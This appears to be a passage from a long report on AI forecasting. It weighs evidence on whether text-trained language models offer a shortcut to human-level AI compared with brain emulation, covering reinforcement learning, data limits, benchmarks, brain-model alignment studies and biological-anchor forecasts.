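Suppose a base model, one that has finished pretraining but not post-training, solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds, is 92%. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, average pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@128 falls to 50%. The trained model does far better on a single attempt but can no longer solve the second problem.

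Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about nine percentage points more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The researchers also read the working for the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that a base model had solved. For 24 of them, at least one attempt used correct reasoning, so lucky guesses do not explain the pattern.

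*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports them with 29 problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. When given 64 attempts at each problem, the model solved all 29 even without that training. The paper also found that longer training produced a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

The training formula suggests why the gains are limited. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got round this by first showing the model a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond its limit, and repeating the process over three rounds. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement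 learning lowered it by half a point. But the new ideas probably came from the stronger model, since Yue and colleagues had already found that copying a stronger model's reasoning adds ability.

Experiments that control everything a model has read give better evidence that practice can add something. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models on artificial word problems with two to ten operations. Practice by reinforcement learning never raised pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, on problems of that length. When the models practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond their range, pass@128 on longer problems rose by up to 42 points. Problems with 17 to 20 operations were too hard for practice on them to have this effect.

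In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model on a task that let them see what it had learned. The model first read examples of rules for shortening strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce long strings to a single letter in at most 256 tokens, too few for the hardest problems if it applied one rule at a time. Before reinforcement learning, it failed the 32 hardest problems in all 1,024 attempts. Afterward, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to combine rules, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a". No single step in its earlier training had combined rules this way. However, the model already knew every rule, and it failed at first partly because of the token limit.

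The order of training may matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning broadened the range of problems a model could solve when the model came directly from pretraining, but slightly narrowed it when the model had already studied worked solutions to the same questions. *KARL* (2026) reports gains on tasks where models act as agents, with 37% of previously unsolved tasks at least partly solved after training.

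Reinforcement learning seems mostly to make models more reliable at what they could already sometimes do after reading. It can also teach them to combine known steps into new procedures, provided the problems are only slightly too hard for them. This gives some support to the shortcut of learning from text, since it means that much of the ability was already in the text. But a base model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts is of little use to anyone who can't tell which attempt is right, so reinforcement learning was still necessary.

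### How much text is left?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, since updated) forecasts that sometime between 2026 and 2032, language models will be trained on about as much text as people have made public. Epoch AI's summary of the study puts the usable supply at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% chance that it lies between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. This estimate excludes poor-quality text and allows for training on good text more than once.

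DeepSeek-V3-Base read about a twentieth of that supply. Alibaba's Qwen3, an open model from 2025, read 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as the previous version. Three more doublings would bring the total to 288 trillion, so the forecast is plausible if datasets keep growing. A company that trains a smaller model for longer than usual would reach the limit sooner. Progress could continue after the limit is reached.

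Synthetic data, which is text written by models, can extend the supply of training text. Qwen3's training text included some, and most of the 800,000 examples used to train R1 were solutions that earlier versions of the model had written. DeepSeek discarded the wrong solutions, and this checking added information that the model didn't have. When models are trained repeatedly on unchecked output, each generation loses some of the rarer patterns in human writing. Synthetic data therefore works best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to check, and is harder to rely on for history or law.

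Developers have also moved computing power from reading to practice. DeepSeek used about 147,000 processor hours for the post-training of R1, roughly 5% of what it had used to pretrain the base model. For V3.2, released in December 2025, it reported a share of over 10%. xAI said in July 2025 that it had used about as much computing for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to work on reinforcement learning and alignment as well as pretraining. But practice needs problems with reliable answers, which are also in limited supply. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail to learn from some problems even when they occasionally get them right.

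### What a child manages with

A child has heard roughly 100 million words by the early teens. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 11 trillion, or 110,000 times as many, assuming about three quarters of a word per token. A child of two or three can already hold a simple conversation after hearing perhaps only 10 million words, less than a millionth of the model's total.

The comparison somewhat understates what the model learns, since it can discuss tax law and organic chemistry in several languages. The child also has advantages that a word count leaves out, such as a brain shaped by evolution, a body, and adults who respond to it. But people need far less language to learn to speak than these models do.

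The BabyLM Challenge, which started in 2023, tests how much of this gap better methods can close. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the challenge's two standard tracks limit models to 10 million or 100 million words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that contestants may go through the text ten times and use as much computing power as they like. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learns by filling in hidden words, like BERT, and changes which words it hides as training goes on. Other strong entries combined filling in hidden words with predicting the next word.

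Much of the contest's scoring tests grammar, for instance whether a model gives "the dogs near the gate bark" a higher probability than "the dogs near the gate barks". Success is good evidence that learning grammar doesn't require trillions of words, but little evidence that a model could learn chemistry or conversation from so little text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the 2026 contest, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

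If children learn language faster because they can see, adding pictures should help a model too. In BabyLM's 2024 track for text with images, no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. Captioned pictures are a poor substitute for a child's experience, though, so this result is only weak evidence against the idea.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks text carries too little information to produce human-level AI. In a March 2024 post, he compared it with vision. The two optic nerves have about a million fibres each, and he assumed each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, or 20 million bytes a second in all. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and so has taken in around 10¹⁵ bytes. A large language model of the time was trained on about 10¹³ tokens at two bytes each, one fiftieth as much data, although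 a person would need about 100,000 years to read it.

An obvious objection is that most of those visual bytes are redundant, because a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. LeCun answered that a system that learns by prediction needs such regularity. That may be true, but it doesn't make bytes of vision comparable to bytes of text. Writing records what a great many people observed and thought worth knowing. The sentence "water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" takes about 50 bytes, and a child could look at kettles for years without learning it.

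Blind people also pose a problem for the argument, because they become just as intelligent with far less visual data. LeCun accepted this but said that nobody becomes intelligent without touch, which also carries a lot of information. This is a reasonable answer to Turing's example of Helen Keller, whose teacher spelled words into her hand while she felt the things they named.

Alliancy reported in September 2026, in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, that LeCun still considered language models "not a viable path" to human intelligence. But if text contained too little information for intellectual work, progress on unfamiliar problems should have slowed by now, and it has not.

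### How close are current systems?

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games, but the best model at launch scored about 0.5%. Six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

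| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company | Notes it chooses to write | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, using OpenAI's own features | Its hidden reasoning, with long histories compressed | 99.9% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that the standard harness understates what models can do. The standard harness is still fairer for comparing companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, scored with the standard harness. The adapter seems more appropriate for comparing models with people, because human players don't forget their reasoning after every move.

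ARC Prize also compared Astra's move counts with those of about 500 members of the public. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves on 96% of levels than the median among people who finished the level. Astra kept track of the games in a compact shorthand of its own, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which is close to the symbolic thinking that critics expected neural networks to lack. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and clear goals.

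METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025, although a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks, so the measure is no longer informative about the best models.

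Research is a harder test, since nobody knows the answer in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both sets of results. Repeating one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome. These results suggest that such systems are better at carrying out an experiment than at judging whether it answers the question, though there were only two cases and both models are older than Astra.

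### What is still missing

A 50% time horizon is a poor guide to reliability, which matters more to an employer. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks and is equally likely to go wrong at any point in a task. It would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real failures are not spread so evenly, and a model can sometimes catch its own mistakes. Still, the calculation explains how a system that sometimes finishes two days of skilled work can need supervision for an afternoon's work.

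Learning on the job is a separate weakness. A new employee gets better over months, but a language model's parameters normally stay the same after its release. Whatever it learns about a company or a colleague has to fit into the text it can read at once, or into notes it rereads later. Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games very quickly this way, but its score depended heavily on what it could carry forward. With the adapter it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result with the standard harness. A career lasts much longer than a game, and it is not clear that better notes will be enough.

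LeCun's argument is most convincing about physical skill. Few people have written down how hard to grip a wet glass, and no collection of recorded movements comes close to the web in size. Developers have to gather much of this data slowly, by having people steer robots through tasks or by running simulations. Even if human-level AI only means doing intellectual work, some of that work requires hands, such as running a chemistry experiment or examining a patient. A system that could only read and write would need a person or a robot to do those parts.

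## Did text-trained systems really do without the brain's mechanisms?

Nobody scanned or emulated a brain to build the language models that passed the Turing test. If the shortcut's fourth premise means only this, it is true. Emulation could hardly have helped, since it has yet to reproduce even a worm convincingly. The premise is not quite right if it means that the builders took no ideas from neuroscience, or that their systems don't depend on brains in any way. The builders borrowed some ideas, and the systems learned from text that human brains produced.

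Some researchers adjust language models to fit recordings of brain activity, which The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* calls brain-tuning. But they start with models that already handle language, and they want to learn about the brain.

### What AI took from the study of brains

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) traced much of modern AI to research on brains and behaviour. The table lists some of its examples and what became of each in language models.

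| Idea | Where it came from | Its role in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Networks of simple units that combine their inputs | A 1943 model of neurons as logical devices | Still the basic component |
| Learning by changing the strength of connections | Theories of learning in nerve cells from 1949 and 1958 | Kept, but with a different rule for making the changes |
| Words as lists of numbers | Psychologists' network models of the 1980s and 1990 | Every token becomes such a list |
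| Learning from rewards | Experiments on animal conditioning | Used in post-training |
| Attention | Research on how vision selects parts of a scene | The name and a loose resemblance |
| Replaying stored experiences | A theory of how the brain consolidates memories during sleep | Little or none |

Reinforcement learning draws on specific findings from animal research. Suppose a dog learns that a light means food, and then that a tone means the light. It comes to value the tone, even though the tone never came with food. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, explains this because the learner compares each prediction with the next one instead of waiting for the reward. DeepSeek's method for training R1 is cruder, since it scores the answer only once it is finished.

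The link between human attention and attention in transformers is looser. People looking at a scene concentrate on one part at a time, whereas a transformer scores all the earlier tokens at once and combines information from them. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who introduced attention to machine translation in 2014, later recalled that he was partly inspired by school translation exercises, in which his eyes kept moving between the two texts. He could make this observation about human behavior without neuroscience.

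Steve Potter, the neuroengineer who struggled in 2015 to name higher-level ideas that AI had taken from neuroscience, had a stricter standard than Hassabis and colleagues, who count psychology as neuroscience. According to AI Impacts' notes of the conversation, Potter accepted that AI had used some elements of cognitive science but doubted that these were based on biology. One of his possible examples was a robot whose legs coordinated by sending each other messages, but he didn't know whether its designer had been thinking of nervous systems. Separating psychology from neuroscience removes much of the disagreement. In the table, the simple units come from ideas about nerve cells, while words as lists of numbers and learning from rewards come mainly from psychology.

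Even "borrowing" may be the wrong word for some of this. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Tom Griffiths*, Griffiths, a cognitive scientist then at Berkeley, describes AI and cognitive science as siblings. His example is the Logic Theorist, arguably the first AI program, which Herbert Simon and Allen Newell presented in 1956. They developed it by thinking about how mathematicians find proofs, and it was both a theorem-proving program and a theory of how people prove theorems.

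Hassabis and colleagues also predicted that ideas from neuroscience would become "increasingly indispensable". They argued that the number of possible designs for an intelligent machine is enormous and that very few would work, so it makes sense to study the brain, the one known example. Their paper came out in July 2017, a month after the paper that introduced the transformer. Since then, language models have improved mainly through larger networks, more text and more practice on problems with checkable answers, so the forecast has not held up well for these models. But Hassabis and colleagues wanted to borrow the brain's algorithms rather than copy its neurons, and they thought the physical details mattered less, which is close to the shortcut's premise.

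### Where transformers and brains differ

| | Transformer | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | A program works backwards from each error to calculate how every parameter should change | Synapses seem to change mainly in response to local activity and chemical signals |
| In use | Parameters normally stay fixed | Connections keep changing |
| Signals | Units pass on numbers, once per token | Most neurons send brief pulses, whose timing can matter |
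| Direction | Each token's information goes through the layers once, in order | Many connections loop back |
| Power | Hundreds of watts for each processor, and often several processors | About 20 watts |

The learning rule is probably the most important difference. Text-trained systems learn by backpropagation, a backward calculation that needs the strength of every connection the signal passed through on its way forward. Synapses mostly carry signals one way, and nobody has shown that the brain has an equivalent. Some neuroscientists think the brain might approximate the same result by other means.

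Developers keep a language model's parameters fixed after release partly to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on a second task can overwrite the settings it needed for the first. This mostly avoids the problem. Animals can keep learning with much less forgetting than networks. Hassabis and colleagues describe experiments in which learning enlarged some of the tiny spines that receive signals on a mouse's neurons. The enlarged spines lasted for months, and erasing them made the mouse forget the task. DeepMind used the same principle in a method that slows learning in the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks.

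Transformers also do without the brain's timing. Potter thought the brain's delays, which an engineer might try to eliminate, are useful because evolution matched them to the speed of events in the world. A transformer does the same calculation whether the next token arrives after a millisecond or a week.

### Text as recorded brain output

Everything a language model reads in pretraining comes, directly or indirectly, from people. That text is a partial record of what their brains did. By the roadmap's definitions, a model trained on it is closer to simulation than emulation, because it learns to match the brain's outputs without following the same steps.

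Pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour, as Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, pointed out in *Foom & Doom* (2025). A model that learns to predict what a lawyer would write next can immediately write it. People don't learn this way. Someone can listen to a friend for years and learn to predict when she will swear without picking up the habit.

But text records more than habits. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that language encodes useful abstractions, such as the division of the world into objects, agents and causes. People learn many of these before they can talk, so for them language partly reflects what they already know. A language model starts without them, so its success makes it more plausible that much of this structure is present in language alone. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) makes a similar point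 about working out what a speaker means but does not say. Many researchers had thought this skill was needed to learn language, but language models acquire it by learning language.

So text-trained systems depend on brains, although their builders did not need to understand brains, just as a teacher does not need to understand a child's brain to teach the child. This dependence weakens as models practise on problems that a program can check, because the answers that earn rewards are no longer written by people.

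### Do the models resemble brains anyway?

A system that learns to produce human language might come to resemble a brain inside, even if nobody intended it. To test this, researchers give the same text to a model and to people whose brain activity they are recording. They use some of the sentences to fit a formula that predicts the activity in each part of the brain from the model's internal numbers, then check how well it predicts the activity for the other sentences.

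In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. They divided each model's correlation with the recordings by a ceiling, an estimate of the best correlation the noisy data would allow. GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, reached nearly 100% of the ceiling on two sets and 32% on the third. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is built for prediction too.

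A perfect score did not mean that the model had captured most of what the brain was doing. The percentages are measured against ceilings of only 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20, and a correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the recordings. Much of the rest is probably noise.

*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) provided more direct evidence of prediction. Nine people with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute podcast while electrodes on their brains recorded activity. The recordings contained information about a word up to 800 milliseconds before the speaker said it. To test whether this was simply because neighbouring words are related, the researchers removed the information about the previous word, and the effect remained. In a separate test, 50 people guessed each word in the podcast,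 and their most common guess was also GPT-2's top guess 49% of the time. The researchers concluded that brains and language models both predict words, register how unexpected a word is and represent words in context, but that their internal mechanisms differ.

The study by Schrimpf's group had a serious flaw. Brain readings change slowly, so two sentences read one after the other produce similar readings whatever they are about. The researchers assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, which often put neighbours from the same passage in different sets. A formula could therefore predict the test readings well just from which passage a sentence came from. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built a dummy model that contained no language, only information about which sentences were close together. On the main set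 of recordings, it predicted the readings better than GPT2-XL.

When Feghhi and colleagues kept whole passages together, GPT2-XL still predicted some brain activity. But three simple features accounted for 81% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 90% in another: the length of the sentence, its position in the passage, and a list of numbers for each word that was the same regardless of context. On a second set of recordings, the position of each word in its sentence accounted for 82%. On the third, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

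Schrimpf and colleagues had also found that transformers with random settings matched the brain surprisingly well, and suggested that the design itself might be brain-like. Sentence length and position explained all or nearly all of this match. If it had held up, this finding would have mattered most for the shortcut, because it would have suggested that engineers had found the brain's architecture by accident.

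Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, repeated the analysis with more models. GPT-style models no longer did consistently better than other designs, although models that use context still beat fixed word lists. Hadidi and colleagues stress that many other studies avoided the flaw. Samuel Nastase, who worked on the podcast study, accepted the criticism in *Open reviews* (2025) but listed many papers, including his own group's, that had avoided the flaw by keeping neighbouring data together. He also noted that another team had found the link between how well a model predicts words and how well it matches the brain in much larger samples, of about 100 people each. The link may therefore be real even though the best-known evidence for it was flawed.

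### What the match means

Later studies have mostly confirmed some match between language models and the brain. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* found that the match held under other measures of similarity and appeared only in models trained on human language. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found it in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French.

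Jia (2026) is the main dissenter. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia required a model to beat strict controls, such as the model's own numbers shifted in time, and to reproduce the pattern of similarities between brain areas. None of the 146 comparisons passed. The test may be too strict, though, because in one set of recordings one person's brain failed part of it when used as a model of another's. Jia does not claim that language models can never match brains. A study of vision, *Only Brains Align with Brains*, likewise found that models with high scores for single brain areas often got the relations between areas wrong.

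Even if the match between models and the brain is real, it needn't come from shared mechanisms. The study of three languages found that the surprisingness of words did not explain which layers of a model matched the brain best. Its results fit better with the model and the brain both tracking what words mean. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth had already suggested, in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, that training on prediction happens to find features of language that are useful for many purposes, including whatever the brain does. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) instead attributes the match to the abstract representations that models build, but acknowledges that the reasons for it are still unclear.

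Extending the analogy with flight, Griffiths points out that jets and birds both have to deal with aerodynamics, so engineers and evolution arrived at some of the same solutions. Brains and language models both have to deal with language, so we should expect some similarities between them. These similarities don't show that either copied the other's mechanism.

A model may not need its similarities to the brain to predict words. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes a version of BERT that researchers trained to match brain activity poorly. The match fell significantly for six participants, but the model's ability to predict words did not change significantly. Other language skills may still depend on whatever the model lost.

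### Language and reasoning in separate networks

Neuroscience also provides an argument against the shortcut. When people read or hear sentences, a network of areas mainly on the left side of the brain responds. According to *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, this network does not respond to nonverbal tasks involving numbers, other people's actions or other people's beliefs. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) also points out that some people with aphasia, who have lost language through brain damage, can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems. If thinking happens outside the language network, a machine that learns only language might be fluent but unable to think.

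*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) draws a similar distinction between knowing the rules and patterns of a language and using it to do things in the world. The distinction was a sensible warning about the models of the time, which wrote fluently but reasoned badly.

But the argument is flawed because language records more than the work of the language network. That network may not do arithmetic, but people write down the results, along with their plans, proofs and guesses about each other. To predict such text, a model has to imitate the output of the whole brain. The aphasia cases show that an adult can reason without language, which doesn't rule out a machine learning to reason from it.

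Some evidence even suggests that text can produce counterparts to several brain systems. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) compares families of six specialised models and reports that the models better predict activity in the brain systems that match their speciality. Sentence length and position should help all six about equally, so they are less likely to explain this result than those of the earlier studies.

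### The case for brain-like AI

A brain needs far less language and energy to learn than a model does. DeepSeek used about 2.7 million processor hours to pretrain its base model, which is 1.9 million kilowatt-hours at 700 watts per processor. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 2,600 kilowatt-hours in its first 15 years, about 700 times less.

The brain compares less favorably on energy once the model is in use. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, which is what a brain uses in 43 seconds. Most people would take longer than that to write a few good paragraphs. Millions of users can also share the results of one training run, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning.

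The need for data is a better argument for studying human intelligence than the need for electricity. Griffiths includes learning from very little data among the problems where AI could gain most from studying people, and Hassabis and colleagues say the same about learning new concepts from a few examples and learning continually. A company that can buy more electricity still can't buy a thousand more examples of a rare disease or of its own unusual accounting system.

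In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes argues that most of the brain, including the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns using general-purpose algorithms. Older parts, such as the brainstem, supply the drives that steer this learning. He thinks researchers could work out these algorithms and program them without scanning a brain or simulating individual neurons. He expects the result to work quite differently from a language model, need much less computing power and keep learning as people do.

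The brain is proof that some system can learn this efficiently, but its algorithm may not be simple enough to find. A baby also benefits from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which may have built a great deal into its brain. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, which is far too little to set the strength of every connection but enough for a very complicated learning procedure.

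Attempts to borrow the brain's design also have a mixed record. Potter said in 2015 that turning brain-inspired chips and software into useful products had been slow. The hierarchy in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which its makers compared to the brain, turned out to contribute very little. Engineers might find a more efficient method by trial and error, as they found the transformer, and learn only afterwards whether the brain does something similar. Such a method would not have to replace text, since a machine that learned as efficiently as a child could still read everything people have written.

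## How should the possibility of a shortcut change a forecast?

Human-level AI will arrive as soon as any route works, so a forecast has to allow for routes other than brain emulation. A forecast based only on emulation depends on when scanning and modelling will be good enough. Schons, for example, expects the first human emulation in the late 2040s, with possible delays of decades.

### Adding up the routes

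Let pᵢ be the chance that route i has worked by year t. If the routes are independent, human-level AI fails to arrive by then only if every one of them fails:

P(arrival by t) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If, for illustration, emulation has a 30% chance of working by some year and a shortcut has a 20% chance, and the two are independent, then the chance that both fail is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The chance that at least one works is therefore 44%. Adding the two chances would give 50%, which is too high because it double-counts the cases in which both work.

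Emulation and text training aren't independent, because both need a lot of cheap computing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that computing keeps getting cheaper, and neither route works unless it does. To keep the overall chances at 30% for emulation and 20% for text training, their chances must be 60% and 40% if computing does keep getting cheaper. If the routes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.6), or 38%.

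| How the two routes are related (invented numbers) | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| The shortcut works only where emulation works too | 30% |
| Both depend on cheaper computing | 38% |
| Independent | 44% |
| They never both work, for example because only one can get the money | 50% |

A boom in technology spending might fund both learning from text and copying the brain, which would make the two routes more likely to succeed or fail together. If the research budget is fixed, money spent on one route leaves less for the other.

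The possibility of a shortcut can only bring the expected date of human-level AI forward, because human-level AI arrives by whichever route succeeds first. If emulation were certain to arrive in 2060 and a shortcut had a 20% chance of arriving in 2040, the expected date would be 2056. This assumes that the shortcut doesn't delay emulation. If it drew funding away from emulation and then failed, human-level AI could come later. That risk is probably small, because so few people work on emulation and AI has already made it much easier to trace neurons.

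The forecast date for brain emulation is a reliable estimate of the latest date by which human-level AI will arrive only if emulation is likely to work. People sometimes use it this way because someone could copy a brain if nothing else had worked by then. But if there is a 30% chance that emulation never works, perhaps because it needs more detail than anyone can measure, then even a very late date for emulation supports, on its own, at most 70% confidence that human-level AI will exist by then. Nobody has yet emulated a worm, so it would be rash to assume that the chance of failure is small.

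### Which route gives more warning?

We would probably have years of warning before anyone emulated a human brain. Researchers expect to map all the connections in a mouse brain before those in a human one. The mouse map alone might take five years, and anyone can follow the falling cost of mapping each neuron. Since nobody has a complete mouse map in 2026, a forecaster can put the chance of a human emulation by 2030 close to zero.

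A new algorithm might need none of these steps. A small group could find one using computers it already has, and outsiders might not hear about it until the group published. A lack of visible progress is therefore good evidence against an imminent emulation but weak evidence against an imminent algorithm. If the chance of finding the missing idea were 2% each year (another invented number), it would be about 18% over ten years. Emulation would add almost nothing to the chance of human-level AI in those ten years, so the possibility of a shortcut matters most for the early years of a forecast.

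Language models followed a mixture of the two patterns. Few readers of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer could have guessed that it would lead to a machine that passes the Turing test. Later progress was much easier to follow, because prediction loss fell along regular curves as models grew and companies announced their data centres in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at an earlier forecast, finds only two sharp accelerations in AI's progress. The size of training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and the length of tasks that models can complete began to grow faster around 2024, when models started to use more computing while working on an answer.

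But those smooth curves were little help in predicting particular abilities. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from about 0.5% to over 60% in six months, and nobody could have predicted that from a chart of prediction loss. Forecasters also had as much warning as they did about the text route only because it needed enormous amounts of computing. A method that learned as efficiently as a child might go from a first paper to a finished system before anyone had a trend to extrapolate.

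### The brain as a yardstick

Forecasters can use the brain as a benchmark even if nobody plans to copy it. They usually estimate how much computing a brain does and ask when machines will be able to do as much. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how much computing it would take to match the retina, scaled this up to the whole brain and arrived at 10 trillion operations a second. If the trend in prices continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. His forecast covered the hardware but not the program it would need.

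The best-known modern version comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Transformative AI (TAI) would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Unlike human-level AI, it is defined by its effects rather than the range of its skills. Cotra asked how much computing it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when someone could afford it.

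Cotra could not measure the amount directly, so she used six "biological anchors", each a different guess based on the brain or on how it came about. The medians in the table are from an explainer by Epoch AI, and the weights are Cotra's.

| Anchor | What it assumes training would take | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much computing as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
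| Short horizon | A network somewhat bigger than a brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same network as for the short horizon, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after months or years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
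| Evolution | All the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The "horizon" is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For learning to write grammatical English, this may be about one token, while for learning to run a company it could be years. Cotra calculated the training cost for the three horizon anchors as

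training operations = F × H × n

F is the number of operations the model performs in a subjective second, the time it needs to take in as much as a person does in one second. Cotra's central figure for F was 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain. H is the horizon in subjective seconds, and n is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters. With a horizon of 30,000 seconds, or about eight hours, the median of 3 × 10³⁴ implies about 10¹⁴ examples. Cotra considered the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty because it could be anything from a second to several years.

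The text route is closest to the short-horizon anchor. Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might take most of the computation needed for training, and that longer-term skills could then be learned with little more. She found this plausible but thought a horizon of hours or days was more likely.

Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors because they are competing estimates of the same quantity, the smallest amount of computing that would be enough. The formula for combining routes does not apply to them.

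To turn this into dates, she assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the biggest economy's GDP. She estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

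Cotra's forecast covered one brute-force route, training a single huge model with known methods. She thought it gave too low a chance for later dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then, and too high a chance for early dates, because of unforeseen obstacles such as regulation. The blog Cold Takes drew a looser conclusion that needed fewer of her assumptions. It concluded that AI models would probably match the human brain in size within a decade or so, and that even some of the most demanding anchors would probably become affordable this century.

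### Yudkowsky's criticism and the error that mattered

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 against forecasting AI from the amount of computing the brain does. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. Machines use both electricity and computing very differently from brains, so he thought the brain's computing was no better a guide than its power use. He expected AI to advance through new ideas that no trend in computing would predict, and to reach human level well before 2050.

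Critics of Yudkowsky's essay answered that computing, unlike wattage, had a record of driving progress in AI. Available computing had grown by many factors of ten, and the amount of human research by only a few. Some added that it is useful to know how much computing a brain does, even if that doesn't set a bound on what a machine needs. A forecaster can put a separate range on how efficiently machines use computing compared with brains. Others asked which forecasting method had done better. Yudkowsky had presented Moravec as forecasting human-level AI for 2010, but they read Moravec as expecting only the hardware by then and humanlike machines decades later.

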